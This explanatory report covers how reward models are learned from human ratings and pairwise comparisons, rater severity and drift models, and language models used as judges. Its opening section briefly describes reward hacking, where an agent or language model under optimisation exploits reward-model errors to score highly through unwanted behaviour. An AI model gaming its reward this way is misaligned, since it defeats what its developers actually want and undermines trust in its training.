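# Learning rewards from noisy human ratings, and how the rating scale limits what is recovered

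## Ratings, comparisons and reward models

A reward model is a function that takes an item, such as a chatbot's answer or a short clip of a moving robot, and returns a number that should track how good people would judge the item to be. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its numbers instead of asking a person. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, so the choice of reward sets the agent's goal.

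In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear what to write. Engineers do write such formulas for simpler tasks. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the usual formula for a simulated walking robot rewards survival and forward movement and penalises control effort. If the formula misses something, the agent can collect a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

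People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor put into a formula, so an alternative is to have them judge what the agent does. But an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, fitted a model to them and used the model to score the rest.

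For a language model the construction is simple, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number. The input is a prompt $x$ together with an answer $y$, and the output is an estimated reward $\hat r(x,y)$. They can then train another language model to produce answers with a high estimated reward, by maximising

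$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term, weighted by $\tau$, penalises $\pi$ for how far its answers have drifted from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the reward model has errors, and a language model under strong optimisation tends to exploit them. Reward models can also be used for selection, which takes less compute. For example, a developer can generate ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, or remove every example below some cut-off from a data set before training.

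### One pair of answers, judged three ways

Researchers at Nvidia had annotators judge each answer in a pair both on its own and against the other, so their data make it easy to compare the two methods. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the annotators' guidelines, which include an example prompt asking for four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, in a list with lower-case letters starting from D. Answer A runs from d to g and proposes trees, algae, green spaces and indoor plants. Answer B uses capital letters and recommends, among other things, respiration and exercise, which consume oxygen.

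A rater who gives absolute ratings looks at each answer alone and picks a level on a fixed scale. The helpfulness scale in *HelpSteer2* (2024) has five levels, from 0 for a useless answer to 4 for one that fully meets the spirit of the request. Level 1 means borderline unhelpful but still usable in a small way. Suppose the rater gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 1. In a pairwise comparison, the rater would report only that A is better. In a graded comparison, the rater also chooses how much better, here from "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Under the guidelines, the rater would choose "much better" for this pair.

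| Judgement | Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ratings | A: 4, B: 1 | Where each answer stands on the worded scale, and so the order | Differences too small to change the level |
| Pairwise comparison | A over B | The order | How much better A is, and whether either is good |
| Graded comparison | A much better than B | The order and a rough size of the gap | Whether either is good |

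The last column matters most when both answers are bad. Another example in the guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. A rater scoring each answer can give both a 0. If the rater has to pick a winner instead, the record looks the same as a choice between two excellent answers. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, raise the same complaint about comparisons in robot learning. To deal with this problem, Wang and colleagues added an option for "neither response is valid" and excluded those judgements from the data.

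Ratings can also hide differences between answers that receive the same score. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues found that annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This probably overestimates how often equal ratings hide a real difference, because annotators could not choose "equally good" and the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements out of three to five. If annotators guess between the two "slightly better" options, three out of three will agree a quarter of the time, and at least three out of five will always agree. Some of the 45.5% surely reflects real differences, but we cannot tell how much from this figure alone.

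### From judgements to a number

Models of both kinds of data start from the same assumption: each item has a latent quality $r$, a number nobody observes, and the judgements reflect it imperfectly. For comparisons nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

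Equal qualities give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To train a reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-))}}.$$

The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the preferred answer 3 points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that training with this loss is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

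The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards. With language models, each prompt can even have its own arbitrary constant, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. The best reward model of Wang and colleagues, which finished its training on comparisons, gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on a standard test set. An answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one, so nobody could judge the answer from that score alone.

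The simplest model of an absolute rating is

$$y = r + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ now stands for the rating and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The matching loss is the squared error $(y-\hat r)^2$. The prediction that minimises it is the average rating, so with enough data a flexible model approaches the mean rating that people give to such an item. Scores trained this way stay close to the rating scale, and a 3 still means roughly "mostly helpful". The model is crude, of course: nobody can give a 3.4, and the step from 0 to 1 need not be worth the same as the step from 3 to 4, two problems that the threshold model of the next section addresses.

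### Noise and bias

Noise is the part of the error that shrinks with more data. If $n$ raters judge an item independently, the average of their ratings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. When $\sigma$ is one level, this is half a level with four raters and a tenth of a level with a hundred. A reward model does some of this averaging across similar items, so one noisy rating per item can be enough when there are many items.

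A rating can be modelled as $y = r + b + \varepsilon$, where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is systematic bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Averaging over more raters reduces the noise but leaves the bias, so the average approaches $r + b$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most labellers do this, even a thousand of them will not average the error away, and the reward model will learn to score a confident tone highly.

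Comparisons cancel some biases. A severe rater who rates everything one level too low lowers both items equally, so the choice between them is unaffected. A preference for confident answers doesn't cancel, because one answer may be more confident than the other. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) lists several extensions of the Bradley–Terry model meant to correct for raters' biases.

Comparisons may also introduce their own bias, from the order in which the rater sees the items. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the answer shown second in 41.6% of tasks and the answer shown first in 36.5%. It is unclear whether order caused this difference, because stronger language models may have written more of the second answers, and the helpfulness ratings of the same answers also favored the second more often, 39.3% against 33.9%.

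Bias in ratings can also change over time. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suspected that people who train an agent raise their standards as it improves, and so give less praise for behaviour they praised more early on. They said they had not tested this.

A rater's quirk can act as noise or as bias, depending partly on how items are assigned. One severe rater among fifty adds something close to noise when items are assigned at random. But if that rater scores all of one chatbot's answers, the chatbot will look worse than it is.

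### Counting the human effort

Sample efficiency is the amount of human input that a method needs to reach a given accuracy, either of the reward or of the behaviour trained on it. This definition is useful only with a stated unit, such as labels or items viewed. Two absolute ratings count as two labels and one pairwise comparison counts as one, but both require the rater to look at two items. The rater's time, in minutes, is a third possible unit and usually the one that costs money.

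Measures of how much human feedback a method uses can differ greatly depending on the unit. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour instead of clips lasting a second or two. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work but needed less than ten times as much human time. They also found that longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame, since raters spend the start of any clip working out what is going on.

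The number of labels in a dataset can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues released 7,118 preference pairs, but three to five annotators judged most of them, so there were more individual judgments than pairs. Kharyal and colleagues object that each binary comparison conveys a single bit, which is a measure of information per label. Measuring information per unit of human time would also require timing the annotators.

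### What the reward has to recover

How accurate is accurate enough? That depends on what the reward is for, and four different demands are easy to run together.

The least demanding question is whether an item meets a standard. Filtering training data for answers that are at least "mostly helpful" requires an accurate cut-off, but the order of the answers above it doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on ratings can be used with a fixed cut-off like this, while a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss allows only relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten answers to the same prompt.

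Picking the best of ten answers requires only their order, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change which answer wins. Knox and Stone relied on this in 2009 with an agent that always took the action with the highest predicted approval. Its predictions could be wrong in size as long as they ranked the actions as the trainer would.

Reinforcement learning on a language model needs the size of differences as well. Liu and colleagues give the solution of the penalised objective above:

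$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

A reward advantage of 2 multiplies an answer's odds against the alternative by $e^{2/\tau}$. Doubling all the reward differences changes how the trained model behaves, even though the order of the answers stays the same. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect on the model.

There are cases where the constant matters, and then the reward needs an absolute zero, the point at which an item is worth exactly as much as nothing at all. Take a robot that can end its own task. If every second earns +0.1 it will carry on as long as possible, and if every second earns −0.1 it will stop at once, even when the two rewards rank all the ways of spending a second identically. Christiano and colleagues simply shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero, because comparisons leave the position undetermined. They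 could afford to, since all their episodes had the same length. (They had removed early endings for another reason: an episode that stops when the robot falls over gives away part of the task.)

### From scalar feedback to comparisons and back

Feedback on single items came first. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, let a person train a program to play Tetris by sending it positive or negative signals. By its third game the program cleared more than 50 lines on average. Their paper of the following year describes the general method, in which the trainer presses a button or says "yes" or "no", and the software turns this into a number. The software uses the difference between this number and its own prediction to update the prediction, then takes the action for which it predicts the most approval. It skips the update when the trainer is silent, because silence may only mean that the trainer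 has stopped paying attention. As in an absolute rating, the trainer judged each piece of behaviour on its own, though without a written scale of defined levels.

Christiano and colleagues began the turn to comparisons in 2017, mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They reported this from experience and did not measure it. They did test scores in place of comparisons, but the scores were exact rewards from the simulator, with no human involved. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards there vary widely in scale, which makes the regression hard. On the Atari games, where the researchers had in effect reduced rewards to their sign, neither method was consistently better. The experiment therefore tested how well a reward model can be fitted to each kind of data, and left open whether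 human raters are more consistent when they compare than when they score. Comparisons still became the standard. Researchers used them to train language models for tasks such as summarising text, and in 2022 OpenAI used them to train InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds.

Ratings returned in 2023 with *HelpSteer*, for which about 200 annotators in the United States rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) had half as many answers, but three to five people rated each one, instead of one person. In robot learning, White and colleagues introduced rating-based reinforcement learning in 2024, in which people sort whole stretches of behaviour into classes such as "bad", "okay" and "good". Kharyal and colleagues built on this in 2026 with a method that draws one stretch from each class, ranks the stretches by predicted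 total reward and penalises the squared difference between each stretch's rank and its human-assigned class. The method assumes only that behaviour in a higher class has a higher total reward than behaviour in a lower one, not that the classes are a fixed distance apart.

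## Modelling how a rater turns quality into a rating

To separate noise and bias from quality, a developer has to make assumptions about how raters choose their ratings. Many of these assumptions come from video-quality testing, where a panel, typically of 24 people, watches clips and rates each one from 1 to 5. Others come from education, where examiners differ in how strictly they mark.

### One shift for each rater

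Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, proposed that rater $i$ gives item $j$ the rating

$$y_{ij} = r_j + \Delta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Rater $i$ has the same shift $\Delta_i$ for every clip, so a strict rater is equally strict with good clips and bad ones. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ has mean zero. The shift was estimated by averaging all the ratings of each clip and measuring how far the rater's own ratings lay above or below those averages. Across nine data sets, the shifts typically ranged from −0.6 to 0.6 levels, though one rater scored clips 1.18 levels lower than the rest.

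Subtracting the raters' shifts helped only a little. If every rater has judged every item, the estimated shifts add up to zero, so the averages don't change and only the spread around them shrinks. In six experiments on high-definition television, 2.69% of all pairs of clips became statistically distinguishable after the correction, and 0.08% stopped being distinguishable. The correction matters more when different people rate different items, as they did in HelpSteer.

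Janowski and Pinson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment*, added the difficulty of scoring a clip as another source of error. They also looked at experiments in which people rated the same clips more than once. Nobody repeated their earlier scores exactly, and the random part of the ratings spanned about half the scale. Viola and Janowski (2025), in *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*, fitted distributions to 423 estimates of rater behaviour. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.34 levels, and the median rater's noise had a standard deviation of about 0.65. By these figures, the shift makes up about a fifth of the error variance in a single rating. But only the noise averages out, so once a rater has judged four items from one chatbot, the shift is the larger error in that chatbot's average.

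If the shift can differ freely from item to item, the model cannot recover quality from the ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this case for a single rater, with a separate shift $\Delta_j$ for each item. Even unlimited ratings of item $j$ determine only the sum of its quality and shift, $r_j + \Delta_j$. Any other quality $r'_j$, paired with the shift $\Delta'_j = r_j + \Delta_j - r'_j$, gives exactly the same distribution of ratings. An average rating of 4 could come from an answer of quality 4 rated with no shift, or from an answer of quality 2 whose confident tone raised its rating by two levels. The ratings therefore don't determine even which of two items is better.

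To recover anything, then, a developer has to restrict what the shift depends on. It can depend on the rater alone, as Janowski and Pinson assumed, or on a feature that the developer has measured, such as the length of the answer. Even if the shift depends on the rater alone, the ratings do not determine one constant. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, point out that adding a constant $C$ to every quality and subtracting it from every shift changes no rating. They fix the constant by convention, requiring the shifts to sum to zero, so if the whole panel is lenient, the estimated qualities will be too high by the average leniency.

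In the 2014 data, raters disagreed more about items in the middle of the scale than about items at either end, whereas the additive model with constant noise predicts equal disagreement about bad, middling and good items. Janowski and Pinson attribute the smaller spread at the ends to clipping, where a rater who thinks an item deserves a 5.4 can only give it a 5.

### Cut points between the levels

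The threshold model builds the levels in. The rater perceives the quality $r + \sigma e$, where $e$ is standardised noise, and compares it with a series of cut points $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_{K-1}$. The rating is at most $k$ exactly when the perceived quality is at most $c_k$. Writing $F$ for the cumulative distribution of $e$, we get

$$P(y \le k) = P(r + \sigma e \le c_k) = F\!\left(\frac{c_k - r}{\sigma}\right),$$

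and the probability of one particular level is the difference between two neighbouring values,

$$P(y = k) = F\!\left(\frac{c_k - r}{\sigma}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{c_{k-1} - r}{\sigma}\right),$$

with $c_0 = -\infty$ and $c_K = \infty$. The usual choices for $F$ are the normal and the logistic distribution, which give similar results.

Viola and Janowski use a version of this to simulate experiments. They add the rater's shift and normal noise to the true quality, round to the nearest whole number and replace anything outside the scale with 1 or 5. Rounding amounts to cut points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Take an item of quality 3.2 and a rater with no shift and a noise of 0.65:

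| Level $k$ | Cut point $c_k$ | $(c_k - r)/\sigma$ | At most $k$ | Exactly $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.62 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.08 | 14.1% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.46 | 67.8% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.00 | 97.7% | 29.9% |
| 5 | none | none | 100% | 2.3% |

The average rating is 3.20, so the simple average works well here, but near the top of the scale it understates differences in quality. The same rater gives an item of quality 4.8 an average of 4.65 and one of quality 4.2 an average of 4.18, so the true gap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.48. A reward model trained with squared error will learn the smaller gap. The standard deviation of the ratings also falls, from 0.71 for the item in the table to 0.52 for the item at 4.8, which matches the pattern in the video data.

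Cut points can also describe habits that a single shift can't. For example, some raters avoid the extreme levels. If such a rater's last cut point is 5.1 instead of 4.5, the item of quality 4.8 gets a 5 in 32% of cases rather than 68%. A shift would also lower the rater's other ratings.

The model assumes that one set of cut points and one $\sigma$ apply to all items. We can test this when many people rate each item. The inverse of $F$ converts the observed share of ratings at or below each level into a value of $(c_k - r)/\sigma$. In the table, the values for levels 2 and 3 are 1.54 apart, which is $1/0.65$, and they should be 1.54 apart for every other item too, because $r$ cancels from the difference. If they are closer together for some item, people disagree about it more than the model allows. In an extreme case, half the raters give an answer to a political question a 1 and half give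 it a 5, so the converted values are all zero. A fitted model would place the item's quality near 3, a rating that nobody gave, and no choice of common cut points would fix this, because the two groups want different things.

Large disagreement could also come from raters with different cut points, whose ratings someone has thrown into one pool.

### Severity and scale use

Pooling can do worse than blur the ratings. Suppose one answer has quality 2.5 and another 3.0. Ana, who is 0.8 levels too lenient, rates the worse answer and Ben, who is 0.4 too strict, rates the better one. Leaving out noise and rounding, the answers get 3.3 and 2.6. The pooled data put them in the wrong order, by a wider margin than the true difference. If both people had rated both answers, the data would look like this:

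| | Answer of quality 2.5 | Answer of quality 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Ben | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Both now agree that the second answer is better by 0.5, and Ana's ratings exceed Ben's by 1.2 in each column.

Examiners have the same problem, and the standard tool for it is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for summaries that people and language models rated on five levels, with a separate fit for each kind of rater. In this report's symbols the model is

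$$\log \frac{P(y = k)}{P(y = k-1)} = r_j - \alpha_i - \delta_d - \tau_k.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is rater $i$'s severity, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of getting a high score on criterion $d$ (coherence, say), and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from level $k-1$ to level $k$. All parameters are in logits (log-odds). If two raters differ in severity by 1.2 logits, the milder one has $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels.

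Each step $\tau_k$ is the quality, after allowing for severity and difficulty, at which two neighbouring levels are equally likely. The steps resemble cut points but, unlike cut points, don't have to be in ascending order. When $\tau_3$ is lower than $\tau_2$, level 2 is not the most likely rating at any quality, and analysts take this as a sign that the level isn't working as intended.

**Overlap** between raters lets us separate severity from quality. If Ana and Ben have no answer in common, we can raise Ana's severity and the quality of everything she rated by one logit each and predict the same ratings. A single shared answer rules this out. With more raters, each pair must be linked by a chain of shared answers, but they don't have to share one directly. If Ana shares answers with Ben and Ben shares others with Chloe, we can compare Ana with Chloe. Formally, the graph that joins each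 rater to each answer they rated must be connected.

But one shared item per link is a poor design. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.65, the difference between Ana's and Ben's ratings of a single item has an error with a standard deviation of 0.92, while their true difference is 1.2. Averaging over 25 shared items reduces that error to 0.18. Errors also accumulate when raters are linked through a chain of other raters.

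Randomly assigning items to raters makes it possible to compare the raters' severity without having any item rated twice. The random samples have the same quality on average, so the difference between two raters' average ratings estimates the difference in their severity. When the items' qualities have a standard deviation of 1, the error with 25 items each is about 0.34, almost twice as large as with shared items. This method fails in the case that the earlier section mentioned, where one person rates all of one chatbot's answers.

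The Rasch model also makes strong assumptions. All raters have to be equally consistent, and all criteria have to separate good items from bad ones equally well, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) observe in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. They relax both assumptions by multiplying the right-hand side by a factor that depends on the rater and the criterion. A rater with a low factor gives similar levels to items of very different quality. They also give each rater their own set of steps, their own severity for each criterion and their own bias towards each item.

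This last term brings back the shift for each item that made quality unrecoverable in the additive model. The shift is tolerable here because Mignemi and colleagues assume that each rater's biases towards items average zero, and because raters score items on several criteria. If Ben scores one essay lower than expected on grammar, structure and argument alike, the model can attribute this to his view of the essay. With only one score per rater and item, the model could not distinguish this personal bias from noise. A bias that all raters share is still included in the estimated quality.

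More flexible models need more data per rater, and data sets for reward models often have little. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested how much a simple correction gains on PRISM, a data set in which people from 75 countries scored language-model answers from 0 to 100. He first trained one reward model $\hat r$ on everyone's preferences. Then he fitted each of 1,394 raters a slope and an offset,

$$y_{ij} = a_i\,\hat r_j + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

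and pulled both numbers towards the average of all raters, more strongly for raters with little data. The reward model here does the work of overlap, because it supplies a common estimate of quality even for answers that only one person rated.

With one slope and offset for all raters, the typical error on held-out scores was 25.5 points out of 100. Fitting each rater separately reduced it to 23.7, and pulling those fits towards the average reduced it to 23.3, 8.58% below the common fit. This gain is modest, so most of the error comes from something other than differences in raters' slopes and offsets. An obvious candidate is the imperfect reward model, which picked the preferred answer in only 64% of held-out pairs. Part of the gain remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone habitually scores high helps to predict their next score whatever the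 answer.

Accuracy on pairs stayed at exactly 68.34%, because a positive slope and an offset never change the order of two answers that the same person rated. Raj did not retrain the reward model, so his result does not show what would happen if a developer removed severity from the ratings before training on them. Ana and Ben's example suggests that the order could improve in that case, if severe and lenient raters had judged different kinds of answer.

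### A distorted scale that keeps the order

A rater's scale may be bent as well as shifted or stretched. Ji and colleagues replace the sum of quality and noise with a general function,

$$y = h(r, \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2),$$

and write $\bar h(r)$ for the average rating of an item of quality $r$, which lies between 0 and some maximum $R$. They require three things:

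1. The average rating $\bar h(r)$ is strictly increasing in $r$ and stays between 0 and $R$, with $\bar h(0) = 0$. A better item therefore always has a higher average rating, though the distances may be wrong.
2. For a fixed $r$, the rating is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$, and it scatters symmetrically around its average.
3. The distortion isn't too abrupt. For all $r_1 \ge r_2$, some constant $C$ satisfies $\bar h(r_1) - \bar h(r_2) \le C\,\bar h(r_1 - r_2)$, and the inverse of $\bar h$ obeys a bound of the same form.

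Their example, for qualities between 0 and 1, is

$$h(r,\varepsilon) = r^2 + r^2\,\varepsilon|\varepsilon|.$$

Positive and negative values of $\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$ cancel on average, so $\bar h(r) = r^2$. An item of quality 0.2 gets an average rating of 0.04, and one of quality 0.9 gets 0.81. The standard deviation of the rating is $\sqrt 3\,\sigma^2 r^2$, so it is about twenty times as large for the better item.

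Ji and colleagues motivate the square with opinionated raters, who push low ratings lower and high ratings higher. But the formula only pushes ratings lower, since $r^2$ is below $r$ everywhere between 0 and 1. It shrinks differences among bad items and widens them among good ones. They acknowledge that $\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$ is not a polynomial and say that their theory still covers the example. However, the example also breaks the third condition, at least as stated. For qualities of 1 and 0.99, the left side is 0.0199 and $\bar h(0.01)$ is 0.0001, so $C$ would have to be at least 199, and the required $C$ grows without limit as the two qualities approach each other. Whether this matters depends on which of the two bounds a proof uses.

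The model is only partly realistic. Ratings on a few levels satisfy the first condition under the threshold model, because a higher $r$ always raises the average level. They violate the second near the ends of the scale. For example, the item of quality 4.8 can get a rating far below its average of 4.65 but only slightly above it. The growing noise in the example also conflicts with the video experiments, where people agreed most about the best and worst clips.

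The most important assumption is that the rating depends on the item only through its quality $r$. Two equally good answers must get the same average rating, even if one sounds confident and the other hesitant. If they don't, the condition on order fails for some pair of items, and the model no longer guarantees that the correct order can be recovered. A developer can test the assumption on items whose quality is known independently, such as answers to arithmetic problems.

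Even when the assumption holds, ratings that keep single items in the right order can put averages in the wrong order. Suppose one chatbot's answers all have quality 0.6, while another's have quality 0.2 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The first is better on average, 0.60 against 0.55. If each rating is the square of quality, the average ratings are 0.36 and 0.425, so the second chatbot is rated higher. The best answer to each prompt would still get the highest rating. Ji and colleagues study that kind of choice, and use the model to compare ratings with pairwise comparisons.

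### Drift, halo and careless answers

In the models so far, each rating depends only on the rater and the item. A person's ratings can also change because they get tired, learn the task or remember the previous item.

Mignemi and colleagues add two such effects. One lets a rater's bias towards an item depend on the quality of the item just before it, so that an average essay may look worse after a brilliant one. The other lets the rater's ability to tell good from bad change smoothly over the session, improving with practice or declining with fatigue. Other models let a rater's severity drift. Fitting any of these models requires the order in which each rater saw the items, which a developer has to record when collecting the ratings.

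Drift is most harmful when quality also changes over time. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. If the agent's true quality rises from 2.0 to 3.5 while the trainer becomes stricter by 0.5, the ratings rise only from 2.0 to 3.0 and miss a third of the progress. No analysis of these ratings alone could recover it, because an agent that improved more slowly under a consistent trainer would get the same ratings. Mixing old and new clips in random order would turn most of the drift into noise, and repeating a few clips throughout training would measure the drift.

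Halo is the tendency to let an overall impression influence scores on separate criteria. Raters who like an essay may mark its spelling up along with its argument. Analysts look for halo in the residuals, the differences between the ratings and the fitted model's predictions. Residuals for spelling and argument should be unrelated, but halo makes them rise and fall together. Because of this correlation, five scores contain less information than they would if their errors were independent. Averaging five scores reduces the error variance to 20% of a single score's if the errors are independent, but only to 44% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3.

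Some raters barely look at the items. Li and colleagues handle them within the additive model by giving each rater a separate noise $\sigma_i$, subtracting the rater's shift from each rating, and weighting the result by $1/\sigma_i^2$. Someone who picks levels at random gets a large $\sigma_i$ and therefore little influence. For items spread evenly between 1 and 5, I estimate that this rater gets about an eighth of the weight of a typical rater with a noise of 0.65.

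The description is only approximate, because random answers scatter around the middle of the scale rather than around the true quality. If a tenth of the ratings are random, an item of quality 5 averages 4.8 and an item of quality 1 averages 1.2, however many people rate them. Down-weighting reduces this pull towards the middle but doesn't remove it.

The older approach is to throw out careless raters, which requires a way to recognise them. Viola and Janowski compared two standard rules for this on simulated data, where they knew which raters were careless. One rule drops any rater whose scores correlate below 0.75 with the panel's averages, then recalculates the averages and repeats. It worked better than the other rule, which counts how often a rater's scores fall unusually far from the average. Careless raters weaken the second rule because they widen the spread of the scores, and with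 it the range that counts as usual.

### Language models as raters

Many developers now use language models as raters. Two studies from August 2026 fitted Rasch-type models to such raters, and both found large systematic differences that ordinary agreement figures don't show.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 977 Brazilian school essays in Portuguese and 1,400 essays in English, though one model was unavailable for the English essays. He registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. Every model scored every essay in its set three times, so simple averages could confirm the results of the Rasch model. This check was needed because the Rasch model fitted poorly, with scores for the same essay depending on each other more than it allows.

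On the Brazilian scale from 0 to 1000, the models' average scores spanned 219 points, from 189 below the human scores for the strictest model to 30 above for the mildest. Yet each model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so it could not have revealed this difference in severity. In English, the models' average scores spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. A range over eleven models is naturally wider than a difference between two people, but the models' standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times what the human pair's scores imply.

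Severity matters most for decisions with a fixed cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human scores as correct, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Sunkavalli then estimated each model's shift from 100 essays with human scores and corrected for it. After that, the strict model wrongly failed 10% of the essays and wrongly passed 16%. Across all the models, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and to 154 when he also corrected the slope.

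Much error remained, and part of it may come from the human scores, which were taken from essay-correction websites that do not document their graders. A constant shift is also too simple to describe how the models' scores differed from the human ones. On two of the four English essay sets the models scored better essays more harshly, on one they scored weaker essays more harshly, and on the other they showed no such pattern. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them more stable but did not reduce their bias.

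Language models used as raters drift when the provider changes the version. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined altered severity by 19 to 133 points, some making the model harsher and others more lenient. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect each of four changes with a probability of at least 86%. The smallest change required about 100 essays.

Halo estimates from different studies may not be comparable. The registered test suggested slightly more halo in the models than in trained people, but it compared scores on different essays and criteria. When Sunkavalli had the models score two of the English sets on the same criteria as the people, the median correlations between residuals were 0.19 and 0.37 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. He added this test after seeing the first result and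 considers the question open. In a trial with six cheap models, asking for each criterion's score in a separate request roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

These figures are from a single-author preprint, and the models answered in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring. Rephrasing the English instructions also changed the models' order of severity considerably, so a correction for these shifts estimated with one prompt may not suit another.

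*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a scale that people had already calibrated. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people judged on ten questions, from general sentiment to calls for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions, first for 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each and then for 5,990 others. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values from the human ratings, and estimated only how the models used the scale.

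All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones did this less readily (a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index, $p = 0.0015$). One threshold per model wasn't enough to describe the ratings, because the models applied the overall label of hate speech readily but were less ready than people to say that a comment dehumanised its target or called for genocide. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring levels. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing it fell by a factor of 1.84.

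The models' thresholds also depended on which group a comment attacked. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant deviation. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general threshold would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. When the threshold shifts with the item in this way, quality can't be recovered from the ratings alone. Sachdeva and Boudol could measure the shift because they knew each comment's target and had human values for comparison. They measured how the models differ from people, so some of the difference could come from the people.

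When they fitted the Rasch model to the language models' answers alone, they also found that the steps between levels were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. As a result, some of the five levels were not the most likely answer at any degree of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement), so raters can agree closely on a five-level scale while using it as if it had fewer levels.

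## Working out what ratings can reveal about the reward

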